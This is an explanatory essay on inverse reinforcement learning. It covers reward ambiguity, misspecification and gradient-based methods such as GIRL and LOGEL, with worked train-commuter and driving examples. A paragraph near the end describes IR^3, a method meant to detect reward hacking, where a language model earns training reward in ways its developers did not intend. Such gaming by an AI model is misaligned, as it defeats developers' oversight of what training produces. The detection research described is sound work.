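# What a recovered reward means when the demonstrator is suboptimal, biased or pursuing a goal the model cannot express

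## Rewards, policies and the assumption that links them

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction. A designer writes a reward function, which scores everything that can happen, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the inverse problem both to train machines in skilled tasks and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. By then, economists had spent more than a decade on dynamic discrete choice, a closely related field that estimates people's preferences from their decisions over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields together.

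Engineers want such methods because rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane, distance from pedestrians and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng were both competent drivers, but they did not believe they could say how much weight to give each one.

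### The basic terms

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, a model of a series of decisions made under uncertainty. A commuter's choice between two routes to the office illustrates its parts. The direct train takes 50 minutes. The other train takes 20 minutes to reach a junction, where the commuter changes. On four days in five it arrives in time for the connection, and the rest of the trip takes 20 minutes. Otherwise it arrives late, and the rest takes 50 minutes. Either way, the commuter can choose between two equally good onward services from the junction.

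The *states* are the situations the commuter can be in: at the home station, at the junction in time, at the junction late, or at the office. The *actions* are the trains to board. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state after each action, including the one-in-five chance of arriving late. The *reward* R(s, a, s′) is the score for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. Suppose the commuter loses one point for every minute of travel and w points for every change of train, so w is the most extra minutes the commuter would travel to avoid a change.

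A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, for example the direct train on seven days in ten. The *expected return* of a policy π is the average total reward it earns, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount* γ between 0 and 1:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

The trip ends in two steps, so γ can be 1. The direct train then has an expected return of −50. The connecting route takes 46 minutes on average and has an expected return of −46 − w.

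Minutes and changes are *features*, measurable quantities from which the reward is built. The *feature expectations* of a policy π, written μ(π), are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. They are 50 minutes and no changes for the direct train, and 46 minutes and one change for the other. When the reward is a sum of features weighted by w, the expected return is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return whatever the weights are, and Abbeel and Ng built their method on this fact.

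Let p be the probability of boarding the connecting train. The expected return is −50 + p(4 − w). The *policy gradient* is the slope of expected return with respect to the numbers that define the policy. Here the only such number is p, so the slope is 4 − w. A commuter who mixes the two trains can be optimal only if that slope is zero, because otherwise taking one of them more often would raise the expected return. If w is 10 and the commuter takes the connecting train on three days in ten, the policy's expected return is 1.8 points below the best available, a shortfall called the *suboptimality gap*.

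### The inverse problem and the two choices it needs

In the inverse problem, an observer watches the behaviour of a *demonstrator* and looks for a reward that explains it. The observer knows the states, the actions and usually the dynamics and discount. The reward a method returns is called the *recovered reward*, whether or not the demonstrator pursues anything like it.

Every method starts with a *reward class*, the set of reward functions it can choose from. For the commuter, the class is "one point per minute, w points per change", with w free. This class has no term for the view from the direct train, so if the commuter likes the view, the method can account for that only by raising w.

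A method also needs a *behavioural model*, the assumed rule by which a reward produces a policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes three such rules as standard.

The oldest assumption linking rewards to policies is that the demonstrator is optimal. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q in the current state.

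The *Boltzmann model* allows for mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum over all available actions b

The number β is the *inverse temperature*. At zero the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows the choices approach optimality.

In the *maximum causal entropy model* the demonstrator maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, α times the entropy of its choice at each step. (Entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely.) The resulting policy has the same exponential form, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" value S in place of Q:

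S(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ exp(S(s′, b)/α) ]

The logarithm replaces the value of the best next action with a quantity that also rises with the number of other good actions. Skalse and Abate defend this as a rough picture of limited rationality. They too use a train example, in which someone prone to mistakes may prefer a direct route to a slightly faster one with a connection they could miss.

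For the commuter, the same behaviour and reward class give a different w under each of three assumptions about how reward determines policy. Suppose the observer sees the commuter take the direct train on 70% of days and the connecting train on 30%. If the commuter is optimal, the two trains must be exactly equal in value, so w = 4. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1, the direct train must be better by about 8.5 points, so w is about 12.5. Under the maximum causal entropy model with α = 10, which matches that β, the two onward services at the junction add a bonus of about 6.9 points to the connecting route for keeping options open. The dislike of changing must also offset this bonus, so w is about 19.4.

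The exponential formula also leaves open why the demonstrator's choices vary. Rawat and Rust point out that the Boltzmann version treats the variation as error in optimising, while the entropy version treats it as a direct preference for mixing. In the economists' models, the person chooses optimally every time but responds to passing circumstances that the observer cannot see, such as rain or a heavy bag. If those hidden influences follow a bell-like distribution called the type 1 extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are identical to those of the entropy model. The same fitted policy can therefore describe someone who likes variety or someone who always chooses optimally for reasons the observer cannot see.

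### Why even a perfect demonstrator leaves the reward open

Suppose the commuter takes the direct train every day and the observer correctly assumes that this choice is optimal. Then w could be 4, 12 or 4,000, because every value from 4 upwards makes the behaviour optimal.

With a wider reward class things get worse. Consider rewards that attach to states alone, and relabel the actions so that the demonstrator takes action 1 in every state. Ng and Russell proved that this policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a, each entry of the following list is at least zero, as Jordan Alexander sets out in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018):

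(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R

Here P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities under the two actions, I is the identity matrix and R lists the rewards. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the demonstrator's policy, so the condition means that no other action leads, on average, to better states. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition for any policy. If some R satisfies it, so does any positive multiple of R, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change any of the comparisons.

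*Potential shaping* also preserves the ranking of policies, though less obviously. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, what one step adds for arriving in a state, the next step subtracts for leaving it. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state (for a trip that ends, Φ of the final state must be zero). Every policy faces the same starting states, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. For the commuter, the reward could add 10 points on arrival at the junction and subtract 10 on departure. Read literally, this reward describes someone who enjoys arriving at junctions and hates leaving them, but the best trains to take are the same.

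Reward can also be redistributed among the possible outcomes of a single action, as long as the average stays the same. For example, the commuter could gain 10 extra points for reaching the junction in time and lose 40 for reaching it late. If the chances are four in five and one in five, these changes average to zero. Skalse and Abate prove that, for given dynamics and discount, two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and this kind of redistribution turns one into the other.

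The same authors work out how much each behavioural model leaves undetermined about the reward when the model is correct. Data from a Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy demonstrator, with β or α known, determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution, which is enough to recover the full ranking of policies. Optimal behaviour reveals less, because it identifies the best actions but, outside the tiniest environments, not how the rest compare. A noisy demonstrator is more informative because the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse it is than the best action. The 70/30 commuter's choices determined w exactly, while the perfect commuter's showed only that it was above 4.

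This ambiguity does little harm while the recovered reward is used in the environment where the method learned it, but it can do harm elsewhere. Suppose the true w is 12.5 and the railway becomes perfectly punctual. The connecting route now takes 40 minutes and has a true return of −52.5, so the direct train, at −50, is still better. But the reward with the extra 10 points for arriving in time, which fitted the old behaviour perfectly, gives the connecting route −42.5, so optimising it selects the wrong train. Skalse and Abate show that after any change in the dynamics, however small, two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well may differ about as much as any two rewards can, on a scale that tracks the worst loss from optimising one in place of the other. The same holds for any change in the discount, wherever actions affect what happens next.

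Potential shaping still leaves the optimal policies unchanged under new dynamics if the method defines the shaping term on individual transitions. Rawat and Rust note that this fails if the method averages Φ(s′) over the old dynamics and adds the result to a reward that depends only on state and action.

Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that watching the demonstrator in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward up to a constant. To identify the reward, economists more often assume that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. Rawat and Rust call that assumption "far from innocuous" because if it is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

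Even when all the observer's assumptions are correct, the reward can be ambiguous because many rewards explain the same behaviour. The observer may also face a different problem, *misspecification*, in which the assumptions do not match how the behaviour arose. The demonstrator may not be noisy in the way the model supposes, may care about something outside the reward class, or may have different beliefs about the dynamics. There may then be no reward in the class that explains the behaviour, or there may be one that explains it perfectly but is false. More data narrows the candidates to the rewards that fit, but it does not protect against a false reward that fits perfectly.

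### Three uses of a recovered reward

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. The least demanding use is imitation, where the aim is a policy that does as well as the demonstrator's in the same environment. Abbeel and Ng showed that imitation does not require the true reward. If a policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the two returns differ by at most ε for any reward weights of length at most 1. Their algorithm proposes weights, trains a policy on them, compares feature expectations and repeats. The weights serve to guide the search, and Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

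Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. For the commuter, the reward is log 0.7 for the direct train and log 0.3 for the other. Under the entropy model with α = 1, this reward exactly reproduces the behaviour of any demonstrator who gives every action some chance, but it contains no information beyond that behaviour.

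Researchers hope that a reward will support prediction and action in new circumstances, where a bare record of actions would not, and sometimes it does. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter route-recommendation model for Google Maps, based on 110 million trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. The log-probability reward would not carry over. If the railway became punctual, this reward would still predict that the commuter catches the connecting train on 30% of days, whereas a Boltzmann commuter with β = 0.1 and w = 12.5 would take it on about 44%.

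The most demanding use is learning what the demonstrator wants, so as to serve those wants or to judge whether some change leaves people better off. Economists do this when they estimate that most Danes would gain from a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol. Skalse and Abate write that whether the inferred preferences match the demonstrator's true intentions is crucial in this third use, but not fundamentally important in imitation. Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, attribute the difficulty to machine learning being good at accurately predicting signals it can observe, such as behaviour, but less useful for inferring the values of hidden variables, such as what someone wants.

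An error that goes unnoticed in imitation can still ruin the inference about what someone wants. In another version of the example, the commuter does not mind changing trains at all, so the true w is zero, but believes that connections fail a little over six times in ten, when they actually fail twice in ten. With β = 0.1, that mistaken belief leads the commuter to take the direct train on 70% of days. An observer who assumes that the commuter knows the real odds recovers w = 12.5, as before. This reward reproduces the commuter's choices perfectly, but a travel assistant that treated it as what the commuter wants would book trips up to 12 minutes longer to avoid a change that the commuter does not mind. If someone told the commuter the true odds, use of the connecting train would rise to about 60% of days, whereas the recovered reward predicts that it would stay at 30%. Observing more mornings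 at the same station would not expose the error while the mistaken belief persisted, because both explanations would fit those choices equally well.

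## The reward that leaves the smallest policy gradient

The commuter who mixes two trains can be optimal only if the policy gradient is zero, and the same holds for policies with many adjustable parameters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization* (Pirotta and Restelli, 2016) introduces *gradient inverse reinforcement learning* (GIRL), an algorithm based on this condition. GIRL searches the reward class for the reward whose policy gradient is closest to zero at the demonstrator's policy.

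GIRL trains no policies and needs only the recorded demonstrations, whereas Abbeel and Ng's algorithm trains a new policy for every set of weights it tries, which requires a simulator or access to the real environment. GIRL also returns an answer when no reward in the class brings the gradient to zero, but the meaning of that answer is much less clear.

### From recorded behaviour to reward weights

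The observer begins with a family of policies that vary smoothly with a list of parameters θ. When the demonstrator chooses among a few options, such as trains, the policy might score each option and turn the scores into probabilities with an exponential formula. When the action is a continuous quantity, such as a steering force, the policy might be a bell curve whose centre depends on the state. The observer picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable.

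The next step is to estimate one gradient for each reward feature. Let Jᵢ be the expected discounted total of feature φᵢ. Its gradient is

∇Jᵢ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) (∇log π(a₀ | s₀) + … + ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)) ]

Each term ∇log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more likely in state s. The formula multiplies that direction by the amount of the feature accumulated from that action onward. If hard acceleration tends to come before high speed, the gradient for speed points towards policies that accelerate hard more often. The observer can estimate the average from the demonstrations alone, without knowing the dynamics.

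When the reward is a weighted sum of features, its policy gradient is the same weighted sum of the feature gradients. GIRL chooses weights ωᵢ that are non-negative, add up to one and minimise the length of that sum:

‖ω₁∇J₁ + … + ω_q∇J_q‖

The problem is convex, so any minimum a standard solver finds is the global one. The policy gradient that remains at the best weights is the *residual gradient*. "Minimum norm" refers to the length of the policy gradient, not the size of the reward weights, which some other methods minimise.

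Without a constraint on the weights, the method would always return a reward of zero everywhere. Pirotta and Restelli's constraint forbids negative weights, so it preserves generality only if the designer already knows which features the demonstrator likes and which it dislikes. They describe it as losing no generality, without that condition. Adding a sign-flipped copy of each feature does not help, because equal weights on a feature and its copy again give a reward of zero. A constant feature would receive all the weight, because its gradient is zero. Pirotta and Restelli therefore remove constant and duplicate features beforehand.

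For the commuter, the features are minutes and changes, both with a minus sign so that more is better. Raising the probability p of boarding the connecting train improves the minutes feature at a rate of 4 and worsens the changes feature at a rate of 1. Weights of 0.2 on minutes and 0.8 on changes cancel the two slopes, which again gives w = 4. But GIRL would return the same answer for a commuter who boards the connecting train on 30% of days and for one who boards it on 1%, because neither slope depends on p. With one policy parameter and two features whose slopes have opposite signs, the residual was certain to be zero whatever the commuter did. A zero residual is evidence of a good fit only when the policy has enough parameters to make zero hard to reach.

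### When the gradients do not cancel

When a policy has two parameters, the policy gradient for each reward feature can be drawn as an arrow from the origin. With two features, the arrows might end at (3, 1) and (−1, 2). Every mixture that the constraint allows then ends on the line segment between the two tips. With more features, the end points fill the *convex hull* of the tips, the shape inside a rubber band stretched around them. GIRL finds the point of the hull nearest the origin, and the residual gradient is the arrow to that point. If the hull contains the origin, the residual is zero.

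With weight ω on the first feature, the mixture is (4ω − 1, 2 − ω). Its squared length is 17ω² − 12ω + 5, which is smallest at ω = 6/17. The weights are about 0.35 and 0.65, and the residual is (0.41, 1.65), with length 1.70.

Moving the policy parameters by ε times this residual, for small ε, raises both feature totals by about 2.88ε. In general, every feature total rises at a rate of at least the squared length of the residual, because the residual is the point of a convex shape nearest the origin. If the gradient estimates are accurate, a non-zero residual therefore means that the demonstrator could have raised every feature total at once, so no reward in the class makes its policy optimal.

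Pirotta and Restelli explain this using the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which improving one feature total requires worsening another. A demonstrator who is optimal for some weighting of the features is on the frontier, and the weights are perpendicular to the frontier at that point. Their faster version of the algorithm, plane GIRL (PGIRL), computes this perpendicular directly. In the example, a step along the first gradient changes the two feature totals at rates of 10 and −1, and a step along the second changes them at rates of −1 and 5. The perpendicular to the line through (10, −1) and (−1, 5) is (6, 11), again giving weights of 6/17 and 11/17. PGIRL matches GIRL whenever the perpendicular has no negative entries.

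If the demonstrator is off the frontier, there is no tangent for the weights to be perpendicular to, so they need another interpretation. Pirotta and Restelli read them as the reward "that induces the minimum change in the policy parameters", and in that sense the one that best explains the behaviour. If the demonstrator began to improve by following the gradient, its first step would be shortest under this reward. The length of that step may be a poor guide to how far away the optimal policy is. Pirotta and Restelli add that the result is reliable only while the residual is small, since otherwise the optimal policy for the recovered reward can be arbitrarily different from the demonstrator's. They say that how small it has to be depends on the problem. The residual could come from a missing feature, a suboptimal demonstrator or too little data, and its size alone does not show which.

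### The answer depends on the units

The "minimum change in the policy parameters" depends on the units used to measure them. Suppose the second policy parameter is a distance, and the observer records it in yards instead of feet. The return rises three times as fast per yard as per foot, so the second entry of each gradient triples, giving (3, 3) and (−1, 6). The nearest point to the origin is now (2.52, 3.36), and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The first feature's weight has risen from about a third to almost nine-tenths, although the demonstrator's behavior hasn't changed.

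The units of the features matter too. If the observer measures the first feature in units ten times as large, its gradient shrinks to (0.3, 0.1), and a mixture can get close to the origin by putting most of its weight on that feature. The table gives the results for all three choices, with the weights converted back to the original units.

| Choice of units | Gradients | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Residual length |
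|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) and (−1, 2) | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.70 |
| Second policy parameter in yards | (3, 3) and (−1, 6) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 4.20 |
| First feature in units ten times as large | (0.3, 0.1) and (−1, 2) | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The choice of units doesn't affect the answer when some reward brings the gradient exactly to zero. For example, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 cancel the gradients (3, 1) and (−6, −2). Switching to yards changes the gradients to (3, 3) and (−6, −6), which the same weights cancel. Any smooth change of policy parameters multiplies all the gradients by the same matrix, so a weighted sum that was zero stays zero. The units therefore affect the answer precisely when no reward in the class fits, which is when the answer depends on the "minimum change" reading for its justification. The residual length also varies with the units, so a cut-off such as "trust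 the result below 0.5" has no fixed meaning.

*Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) introduces a variant, Σ-GIRL, which largely removes this dependence, though it was designed to allow for sampling error in the gradients. Σ-GIRL measures the residual against the statistical uncertainty of the gradient estimates, so a deviation in a noisy direction counts for less. Recording a parameter in yards instead of feet triples both a slope and its standard error, and the two effects cancel. The effects of rescaling a feature also cancel, as long as the observer uses the full covariance of the estimates without further adjustment. Plain GIRL is the special case in which the uncertainty has a particular simple form.

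In a two-dimensional control problem where the demonstrator's second action was much noisier than its first, Σ-GIRL recovered weights closer to the true ones than GIRL did. But Σ-GIRL assumes that the true gradient is zero for some reward in the class and treats the whole residual as sampling noise. If the demonstrator is suboptimal, the recovered weights depend on which gradient entries were hardest to estimate, which has little to do with what the demonstrator wants.

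### Why a flat slope is weak evidence of a good policy

The slope of a function is zero at a maximum, but also at a minimum and at a saddle point, which is a peak in one direction and a trough in another. For example, suppose a person stands exactly midway along a corridor with a loudspeaker at each end, and the two features are the squared distances from the loudspeakers. A small step to the right raises one feature as fast as it lowers the other, so GIRL returns equal weights with a residual of zero. This reward implies that the person wants to get away from both loudspeakers, yet the middle is the worst place in the corridor under it, and either end would give twice the reward.

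A small slope can also occur with a large loss. Suppose that the probability of boarding the connecting train is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so the slope of expected return with respect to the parameter θ is p(1 − p)(4 − w). Suppose also that the reward class contains only rewards with w of 12 or more. If one commuter boards the connecting train on 1% of days and another on 99%, w = 12 gives the smallest gradient for both, with a length of 0.08. Under that reward, the first commuter's policy is almost optimal, with a suboptimality gap of 0.08 points, while the second commuter's gap is 7.92 out of a possible 8.

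The slope is small for the second commuter because near-certain choices barely respond to small changes in θ. As p approaches one, the residual shrinks towards zero while the gap grows. So with policies of this form, a demonstrator who makes the same mistake every time can leave a smaller residual than one who makes it occasionally, and that small residual can be mistaken for a near-perfect fit.

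The residual does limit the gap when the expected return is a concave function of the policy parameters. The gap is then at most the length of the gradient times the distance to the best parameters. But returns are rarely concave in those parameters, and for the commuter the best θ is infinitely far away.

### Adding a test of curvature

In *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017) use a second-order criterion to distinguish peaks from valleys and saddles. A zero gradient is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, so they also examine the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the return curves around the demonstrator's policy. At a peak, the return curves downwards in every direction.

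Their algorithm also needs no hand-picked features. It starts from a fitted policy and considers functions Q(s, a) that could represent the long-run value of each action. The policy gradient is an average of Q(s, a) multiplied by ∇log π(a | s), so it vanishes for any Q that is uncorrelated, in a suitable sense, with ∇log π. Standard linear algebra gives a basis for these functions on the states and actions that the demonstrator visited. The algorithm turns each basis function into a reward feature by subtracting its average value in each state.

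The algorithm then estimates the Hessian for every feature, discards features for which the demonstrator is at a saddle point, and reverses the sign of those for which the demonstrator is at a local minimum. In the corridor, the reversal would yield a reward for staying close to both loudspeakers, which is highest in the middle. The algorithm then weights the remaining features by their total curvature, so that the reward has a sharp peak and heavily penalises departures from the demonstrator's policy. This weighting is a shortcut, since the exact optimisation was too slow for realistic problems. The Hessian test is also local, so it cannot rule out a much better policy far away.

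The result depends heavily on the policy family. Metelli and colleagues point out that every reward that passes the zero-gradient test for a rich family also passes it for a simpler family contained in it, so a richer family leaves fewer candidates. The richest family has a separate parameter for every action in every state. With that family, if the demonstrator gives every action a nonzero probability, the only functions Q that survive are those with the same value for all actions in a state. Such a demonstrator can be optimal only if it is indifferent everywhere, and after the subtraction step every reward feature is zero. The algorithm gives an informative reward only because the observer has chosen a more restrictive family, in which changing the behaviour in one state also changes it in others.

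Metelli and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method does not need to distinguish optimal from suboptimal demonstrators, because it can always construct rewards with a zero gradient. This is reasonable for imitation but a drawback for learning what someone wants, because it removes the residual that might have revealed a bad fit. If the demonstrator has a consistent bad habit, the algorithm looks for a reward that makes the habit look right, and among those it favours one that penalises deviations from the habit.

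### What the experiments tested

Most of Pirotta and Restelli's experiments used linear-quadratic control, in which an agent steers a system towards a target and receives a penalty that grows with the square of its distance from the target and of its effort. They drew 20 random sets of true weights for each of several problem sizes, up to 20 dimensions, and generated five datasets for each set. When the observer knew the demonstrator's policy, the error in the recovered weights fell as the number of trajectories grew. In two dimensions, basic gradient estimators did worse with 1,000 trajectories than estimators with a standard noise-reduction step did with 10. In five dimensions, the plane version took under two seconds on 1,000 trajectories, while ordinary GIRL took between four minutes and an hour.

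The observer then had to fit the policy from data, in a one-dimensional problem where the correct policy is a straight line. When it fit a cubic polynomial instead of a line, the error still fell steadily. When it used five bell-shaped functions, one of the three gradient estimators did not improve even after 1,000 trajectories.

The demonstrator was imperfect only in the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. There, the demonstrator took a random action 10% of the time. Pirotta and Restelli trained a new policy on each recovered reward and counted the steps it needed to reach the goal. PGIRL beat the four methods they compared it with when there were very few samples, but ranked in the middle when there were more. When they investigated why, they found that its reward favoured low speeds near the goal, which added a few steps.

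These results are good evidence that GIRL works when its assumptions hold, but we can learn little from them about suboptimal demonstrators. Pirotta and Restelli did not vary how suboptimal the demonstrator was, so their experiments cannot show how the error grows with the residual or at what point GIRL might become unreliable. Occasional random actions are also a mild fault, because they do not favour a particular wrong goal. A driver who always braked too late would be a harder test.

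In a simulated taxi task, Metelli and colleagues used 100 trajectories to compare a demonstrator without added noise and one that acted at random 10% of the time. In both cases, a new agent learned faster from the recovered reward than from the true one. Policies copied directly from the demonstrations performed much worse with the noise. In a car-on-a-hill task with the same noise level, 20 trajectories were enough for the recovered reward to speed up learning.

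They also compared their method with GIRL on linear-quadratic control, giving GIRL squared features in one case and absolute values, which cannot express a quadratic cost, in the other. An agent trained on their reward came closer to the demonstrator's policy, and did so faster, than agents trained on either GIRL reward or the true reward. This is useful for imitation, and expected, because their reward was designed to penalise departures from the demonstrator's policy. The result does not show whether their reward matches the demonstrator's goal.

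### A demonstrator who is still learning

A non-zero gradient may also mean that the demonstrator has not finished learning. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, give the example of a driver practising on a new circuit, whose early mistakes reveal which situations to avoid. Their algorithm, LOGEL, assumes that the learner improves by moving its policy parameters along the gradient of its own expected return:

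θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ(ω₁∇J₁ + … + ω_q∇J_q)

Here αₜ is the step size, and the expression in brackets is the combined gradient whose length GIRL minimizes. LOGEL finds the weights that make it match the change in the learner's policy. The observer collects trajectories from several stages of learning, fits a policy to each stage, computes the changes between the policies and then finds the weights by least squares. If the step sizes are unknown, the algorithm alternates between estimating them and estimating the weights.

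Suppose that the gradients are again (3, 1) and (−1, 2) and that the learner's true weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Its gradient is then (2.2, 1.2), and a step size of 0.1 changes its parameters by (0.22, 0.12). LOGEL solves for the weights and recovers them exactly. GIRL, applied to the first policy alone, would return 0.35 and 0.65, because the gradient under the true reward has length 2.5 and these weights give a shorter one. There is no reason to expect the true reward to have a small gradient when the learner has just started.

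A single snapshot of behaviour cannot show whether the demonstrator is still improving or has settled into an imperfect routine. A second snapshot can help show whether the policy is still changing, which matters because LOGEL infers the reward from those changes.

LOGEL is also sensitive to units. If the observer records the second parameter in yards, the gradients become (3, 3) and (−1, 6) and the learner's step becomes (0.22, 0.04). The best-fitting weights are now in the ratio 0.065 to −0.026, so the observer concludes that the learner dislikes the second feature, which it actually likes. Under the learning interpretation, at least one choice of parameters is right, the ones that the learner adjusts, but nobody knows what those are for a human learner.

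The method worked better in experiments than this example might suggest. In a gridworld with five regions of different value, LOGEL recovered good weights from a single learning step when the gradient estimates were accurate, and from several steps when they were noisy. It also worked with four kinds of learner, including a Q-learner, which estimates the value of each action and does not follow a policy gradient. An earlier method by Jacq and colleagues, which assumes that the learner's policy keeps improving, failed with the gradient-based learner and needed more steps with two of the others. In two simulated robot tasks, Reacher and Hopper, LOGEL found rewards from which a new agent could learn, though more slowly in Reacher.

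Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli also tested LOGEL on a simulated driver learning to enter a busy road. The true reward put a weight of 0.998 on avoiding crashes and 0.0017 on saving time, and LOGEL recovered weights of 0.942 and 0.040. A crash is as bad as almost 600 time steps of delay under the true reward but only about 24 under the recovered one, so a car that optimised the recovered reward would take risks that the original driver would not. The two sets of weights still look similar on a bar chart, and Ramponi and colleagues call them "quite similar".

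*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) extends the idea of inferring goals from change. The observer sees only the successive parameter estimates of agents that use noisy gradient steps to increase a reward. It reconstructs the reward in real time without controlling where the agents explore. The result is a map from policy parameters to expected reward, so it does not by itself identify which states or outcomes the agents value.

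*IR$^3$* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, though without policy gradients. It compares a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train the model towards responses that people prefer. A separate network learns to pick out the trained model's response from a set in which all the others come from the original model. Its scores serve as the recovered reward, and they estimate how much more likely training has made each response. The aim is to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways that its developers did not intend, and a reward that describes what training actually did is useful for that. But such a reward exists for almost any pair of models, much as the logarithm of the commuter's choice probabilities always reproduces the commuter's behaviour. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the trained model pursues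 the recovered reward as a goal.

How much an observer can learn from a learner depends on how the learner learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) first consider an observer who knows only that the learner's average shortfall per decision approaches zero over time. They prove that in general this observer can identify the best action in each state and nothing more. A learner who takes the same action from the first day meets the condition whether that action is far better than the others or all the actions are equally good. An observer of the commuter who takes the direct train every day likewise learns only that w is at least 4.

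The observer can do better if the learner's choices converge to a Boltzmann policy with a known β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse a simple strategy in which the observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and finds the values that would produce those frequencies. Early mistakes stay in the count, but their influence fades. If the learner's accumulated errors grow no faster than the square root of the number of decisions, the observer's average error shrinks to zero, once an arbitrary constant in the values is fixed. The guarantee is weakest when the learner rarely takes some actions, because the observer then has little evidence of how bad they are.

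## Three reasons why no reward in the class fits

Pirotta and Restelli give three possible causes of a non-zero residual gradient: a reward that the class cannot express, a suboptimal demonstrator, or a sample too small for a reliable estimate. The observer may also be wrong about the demonstrator's situation, such as which actions were available or what they were likely to lead to. This fourth cause is easy to overlook because inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes the actions and dynamics are known.

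Suppose a driver can take route A, which scores 3 for speed and 3 for comfort, or route B, which scores 2 for each. The observer sees the driver take B. The reward class contains every weighted sum of speed and comfort whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. Every reward in the class gives A a value of 3 and B a value of 2, so none of them fits the driver's choice, and all of them leave the same suboptimality gap of 1.

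Several things could explain this observation. Route B may run along the coast, and the driver may like the view, which is not one of the features. The driver may not know that A exists, or may take B out of habit. Or the driver may normally take A and have missed the turning that day. A car serving this driver should take B if the driver chose it for the view, but probably A otherwise.

If the observer adds the view as a feature, with a score of 4 for B and 0 for A, any weight of at least 0.2 on the view makes B optimal. But the observer could also get a perfect fit by allowing negative weights. With −0.5 on each of the original features, A has a reward of −3 and B has a reward of −2, so the driver appears to dislike both speed and comfort. A car that optimised this reward would choose the slowest and roughest road available.

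Further observations can help tell the explanations apart. The table shows which route the driver would take under each explanation if the observer made one change at a time.

| Explanation | More trips, nothing changed | Someone tells the driver about A | A new wall hides the view from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver likes the view | B | B | A |
| The driver does not know about A | B | A | B |
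| The driver takes B out of habit | B | B | B |
| The driver missed a turning once | Mostly A | Mostly A | Mostly A |

Real cases are harder to tell apart. Hearing about A might break the habit, and a driver whose lorry is too tall for a bridge on A would seem to be acting out of habit in all three tests. The last column also requires an observer who has already thought of the view.

### What more data can fix

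A Boltzmann driver with β = 2 who values speed and comfort takes B on about 12% of trips. Seeing B once is unremarkable, but the chance of seeing it ten times in a row is below one in a billion. More trips quickly rule out the missed turning, but they do not distinguish between the other three explanations.

For the plane version of GIRL, Pirotta and Restelli prove a limit on the damage that sampling error can do. Let ε be the largest error in any of the estimated feature gradients, and let ρ be the radius of the largest ball that fits inside their convex hull (for two features, half the length of the line segment between them). The distance between the true weights and the recovered weights is then at most

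√( 2 (1 − √(1 − (ε/ρ)²)) )

For the gradients (3, 1) and (−6, −2), which cancel with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, ρ is 4.74. If the gradients are off by up to 0.5, the weights are off by at most 0.11, and if the gradients are off by up to 2, the weights are off by at most 0.43. When ε reaches ρ, the bound rises to √2, the distance between putting all the weight on one feature and putting all of it on another, so it no longer rules anything out.

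Accurate gradients are not enough if ρ is also small, which happens when the feature gradients are nearly the same. For the driver, raising the probability of taking A improves speed and comfort at the same rate, so the hull is a single point and ρ is zero. Recording more trips would not help the observer learn how the driver weighs speed against comfort, because the driver never has to give up one for the other when choosing between these two routes.

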